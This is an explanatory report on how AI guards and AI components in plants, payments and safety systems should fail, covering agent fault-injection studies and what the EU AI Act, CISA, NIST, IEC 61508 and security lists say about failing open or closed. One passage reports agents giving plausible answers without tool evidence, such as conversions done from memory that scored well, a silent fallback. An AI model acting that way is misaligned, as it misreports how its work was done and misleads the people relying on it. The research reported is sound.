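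An AI guard has a fairly short list of detectable failures, so testing them is manageable. A tester can refuse the connection, delay the reply past the deadline, cut it off halfway or return an empty one. Each test should confirm that the host system takes the intended action, records "not checked" and raises the right alarm.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to faults injected into their tools, using six models and 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. Telling two of the models to check every result made no significant difference, so the host system probably needs its own checks on the values that tools return.

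Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on problems developers had reported on GitHub. Across 1,350 runs, with and without faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 when tools failed. People tend to report lasting faults more than brief ones, and 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so the result comes from a stress test and doesn't predict performance in normal service.

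Agents gave plausible answers without proper evidence from a tool in 6% of runs with faults and nearly 5% of comparable runs without them. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The model's memory was in effect a silent fallback that only a record of tool calls could reveal.

A fix that works for one fault can do nothing for another. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed the same faults before and after each fix. On the weakest of five agents, retrying after timeouts raised the success rate to 100%, from as low as 30%. With outdated data, the success rate stayed at 30% or 40% under every fix tried.

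How reassuring a test is depends on which faults it includes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a recovery test in which 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and the rest are incomplete, malformed or empty replies. An agent could handle all of these well and still accept a complete reply with a wrong number in it.

### False alarms and tests that do damage

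Even alarms that rarely go off by chance become a burden in large numbers. If a company has 200 alarms that each go off by chance once in eight months, it gets about 25 false alarms a month. With one real fault a month, only one alarm in 26 is real, and staff may start ignoring them. Requiring the count to stay high for two five-minute periods would remove nearly all the random false alarms and delay detection by five minutes. It wouldn't remove false alarms with a lasting harmless cause, such as a busy afternoon.

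Testing a failure path can itself cause an outage. Iannillo and colleagues intend their fault injector for staging, a separate copy of a system that serves no real users. The injector labels its faults so that logging software can distinguish them from real ones. But staging may not reproduce real traffic, so tests there can miss gray failures.

A small test on the live system can fill that gap. Removing the guard from 1% of traffic for five minutes would affect about 35 of the chatbot's million daily requests. With the same traffic, the costs used earlier and a fraud rate of 0.1%, the test would cost a payment business about $17 if the system fails open and $170 if it fails closed. The tester also needs a way to stop the test that doesn't depend on the component being tested.

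Observation modes need testing too. API7's gateway has a monitor mode that records what a guard would have blocked and normally lets the traffic through. However, the gateway still blocks requests it can't read by default, so an operator who turns on monitor mode just to watch may interrupt real users.

Operators should repeat these tests after upgrades. In version 0.11.0, API7 changed the default for an unreachable guard from letting requests through to blocking them. A company that relied on the old default could therefore go from failing open to failing closed without changing its configuration file.

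## What do laws and standards require?

The general laws and standards on AI mostly call for a plan for failure but let the designer decide whether the system proceeds or stops. The European Union's AI Act is the only law among the main texts, and its rules on this point don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some narrower rules are more specific. For example, a UN regulation requires a car to slow to a standstill if its driver doesn't respond.

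### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties on failure apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water and electricity supply, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the duties generally do not cover a fraud model at a checkout. They generally do not cover an ordinary coding agent either.

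The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is optional. The article doesn't specify whether systems should fail open or fail closed. If a breast-screening AI fails, a supplier could plan for two radiologists to read each image or for the images to wait, and could argue that either plan complies.

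One of the Act's recitals describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely, which suggests a preference for stopping. Recitals explain the law but create no duties.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This mainly concerns a person stopping an AI that is still running, and it doesn't specify what the host system does next. If an operator stops an AI that sets the pressure in a water network, the pumps could keep the last setpoint, return to a fixed one or shut down. If an operator stops a faulty guard, the host system still has to either let cases through or block them.

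The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than before. These include systems in critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, which may therefore remain outside these rules for longer.

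### Guidance for plants and power grids

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states the clearest preference of any of the general texts. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines.

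In voluntary guidance, the agencies recommend that AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for how badly the AI can perform before they switch. Their safety and emergency procedures should cover AI failures and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

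This works for a producer, such as an AI that schedules pumps, because a fixed schedule can take over, but it works less well for a guard, because bypassing a guard means failing open. The agencies avoid much of this problem by advising that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. If conventional equipment still handles safety, operators can bypass the AI without losing their main protection.

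The fallback also has to remain usable. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails. The agency also advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product can work without constant internet access, and to keep control over when its AI features are on.

The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each operator has to choose its own. Suppose an operator can forecast water demand with an AI or with a simple formula whose average error is 8%. The operator could switch to the formula when the AI's error over the past day exceeds 8%. If the operator returned to the AI as soon as its error fell below 8%, the system might keep switching between the two. Waiting until the error is below 6% would make this less likely.

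NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Under MEASURE 2.6 of that framework, an AI system should be able to "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This covers unfamiliar inputs as well as crashes, so the host system has to recognise unfamiliar inputs before it can respond safely.

NIST leaves the safe response undefined, but suggests that developers test the system under heavy load and in extreme conditions, and record the conditions in which they have shown that it fails safely. A buyer would learn much more from that record than from a general assurance that the product is fail-safe.

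NIST is also preparing a version of its AI risk management framework for critical infrastructure, which *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined in April. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards, lists examples of the AI this version might cover, including systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors". A system that alerts its supervisors this way would not fall back silently.

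### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, requires each safety function to reach or maintain a safe state for a particular danger. The designer works out what that state is. The same vent valve can have two safe states, because opening it protects a tank from bursting and closing it keeps toxic gas away from people nearby.

The current edition dates from 2010 and treats AI mainly as a tool for correcting faults in a control system. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports that the standard doesn't recommend this use. According to *AI at work* (2021), the standard is neutral on it at the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links the objection to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges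 itself after a fault and becomes harder to predict. However, a different part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults.

None of these passages covers what should happen when the AI itself fails. They do suggest that switching to a second AI model after a fault would be hard to justify in a plant, although online services commonly do this.

A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, deals with AI directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. It sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function, as in this example of a boiler with an automatic shutdown:

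| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | Decides when to shut down the boiler |
| A2 | Assists the safety system without deciding | Looks for faults in the shutdown sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | Helps engineers write the shutdown program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it | Chooses the boiler's temperature |
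| D | Is separate and can't affect it | Forecasts fuel prices |

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the boiler needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If a faulty AI keeps setting temperatures so high that the boiler needs a shutdown every year, an accident would happen about once in 100 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before.

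The report also sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, while class II needs extra methods. For class III, the report found no adequate methods at levels A to C. That leaves only level D, where engineers isolate the AI from the safety function. Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III.

One design in the report adds a non-AI backup. The backup can be another controller or a "failsafe null action (e.g. power-off)", so it may continue the work or stop it. The report also requires the system to switch to the backup while it can still reach a safe state, as in the Simplex design.

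A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and that the standard is still in development. The draft in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies to class I AI, and to class II if developers also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

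These standards don't bind anyone unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that companies follow IEC 61508 worldwide, but that it isn't a harmonised EU standard, so following it doesn't give a product a presumption of compliance with EU law. A manufacturer can still use it as supporting evidence.

### Do security texts prefer blocking?

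MITRE lists failing open as a weakness (CWE-636). In 2025, the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications, added a related category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* explains that the category groups 24 weaknesses, including fail-open behaviour. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) adds that it also covers failing to prevent or notice an unusual condition. Following CWE-636 and the OWASP Top 10 is voluntary.

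However, CWE-636 doesn't always call for blocking, because a system may have another secure option. In one of MITRE's examples, an attacker overloads a network switch's address table, and the switch begins sending everyone's traffic to every connection. MITRE suggests limiting how many addresses each connection can add, so that the other connections may keep working normally.

| Text | Legal force | Preferred response to failure |
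|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience, and a safe halt when a person stops the AI |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Continue without the AI |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Fail safely, in either direction |
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Reach a safe state for each danger |
| CWE-636 and the OWASP Top 10 | Voluntary | Choose the more secure state, usually by blocking |

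Safety texts tend to call for a safe state, and security texts tend to favour blocking. The clearest exception is CISA's guidance, which favours keeping the plant running even though security agencies wrote it. The recommendation seems to depend more on what a text is meant to protect than on who wrote it. Blocking usually protects data, but it can endanger a physical process that has to continue.

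Both kinds of text can apply to the same plant, and MITRE lists industrial control systems among the places where CWE-636 may occur. Suppose an AI guard checks commands on a chemical plant's network for signs of an attack and then crashes. If it fails open, an intruder could raise the temperature at which the plant shuts down, but failing closed could stop an operator from opening a cooling valve.

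The cost rule sets a different threshold for each command. Opening the valve unnecessarily might ruin a $20,000 batch, while blocking the command when cooling is needed might cause $2 million in damage, so the plant should allow it unless the chance that it is malicious exceeds 99%. For a change to the shutdown temperature, waiting might cost $500 and a malicious change might cost $2 million, so the plant should block the command if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 0.025%.

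A sensible guard would therefore always let through commands that move the plant towards its safe state, and block changes to the plant's protection when it can't check them. An attacker could still ruin batches by sending commands that the guard always lets through. The emergency shutdown should also work without the guard or the network.

Hospitals have a similar conflict over patient records. If an AI system that checks for suspicious access fails, blocking everyone protects privacy but may hide a drug allergy from an emergency doctor. US health privacy rules require a procedure for obtaining electronic records in an emergency. Many hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor override the block by giving a reason that staff review later. This works because most doctors who override the block have a good reason and can be identified afterwards, which isn't true of an intruder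 using a stolen password.

The new edition of IEC 61508 won't settle such conflicts. Its draft requires designers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but BSI's summary refers them to other publications for security requirements and for advice on coordinating safety with security.

### Who has to write the choice down?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to document how the system meets the Act's requirements. That should include any backup plan the provider relies on for resilience. But the customer often writes the code that handles a timeout. For example, a water company might buy an AI pump controller and write its own program to connect it to the pumps. The supplier's documents could then describe the AI's limits accurately without showing whether the pumps stop when the AI fails.

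The functional-safety standards come closer to requiring a record of the choice between failing open and failing closed. The draft software part of IEC 61508 requires developers to specify the software's safety functions, which they can't do properly without stating each function's safe state. CISA advises but does not require operators to update their own procedures, and this advice would cover the water company's program.

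Regulators can't yet enforce the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act, and no regulator enforces the voluntary texts. The closest examples of enforcement are California's suspension of Cruise's permits and China's freeze on new robotaxi licences. Both authorities acted after incidents on the road, and in their published reasons neither cited a missing record of how the cars should fail. Voluntary guidance could still matter after an accident, because a court may use it to judge what a careful operator would have done.
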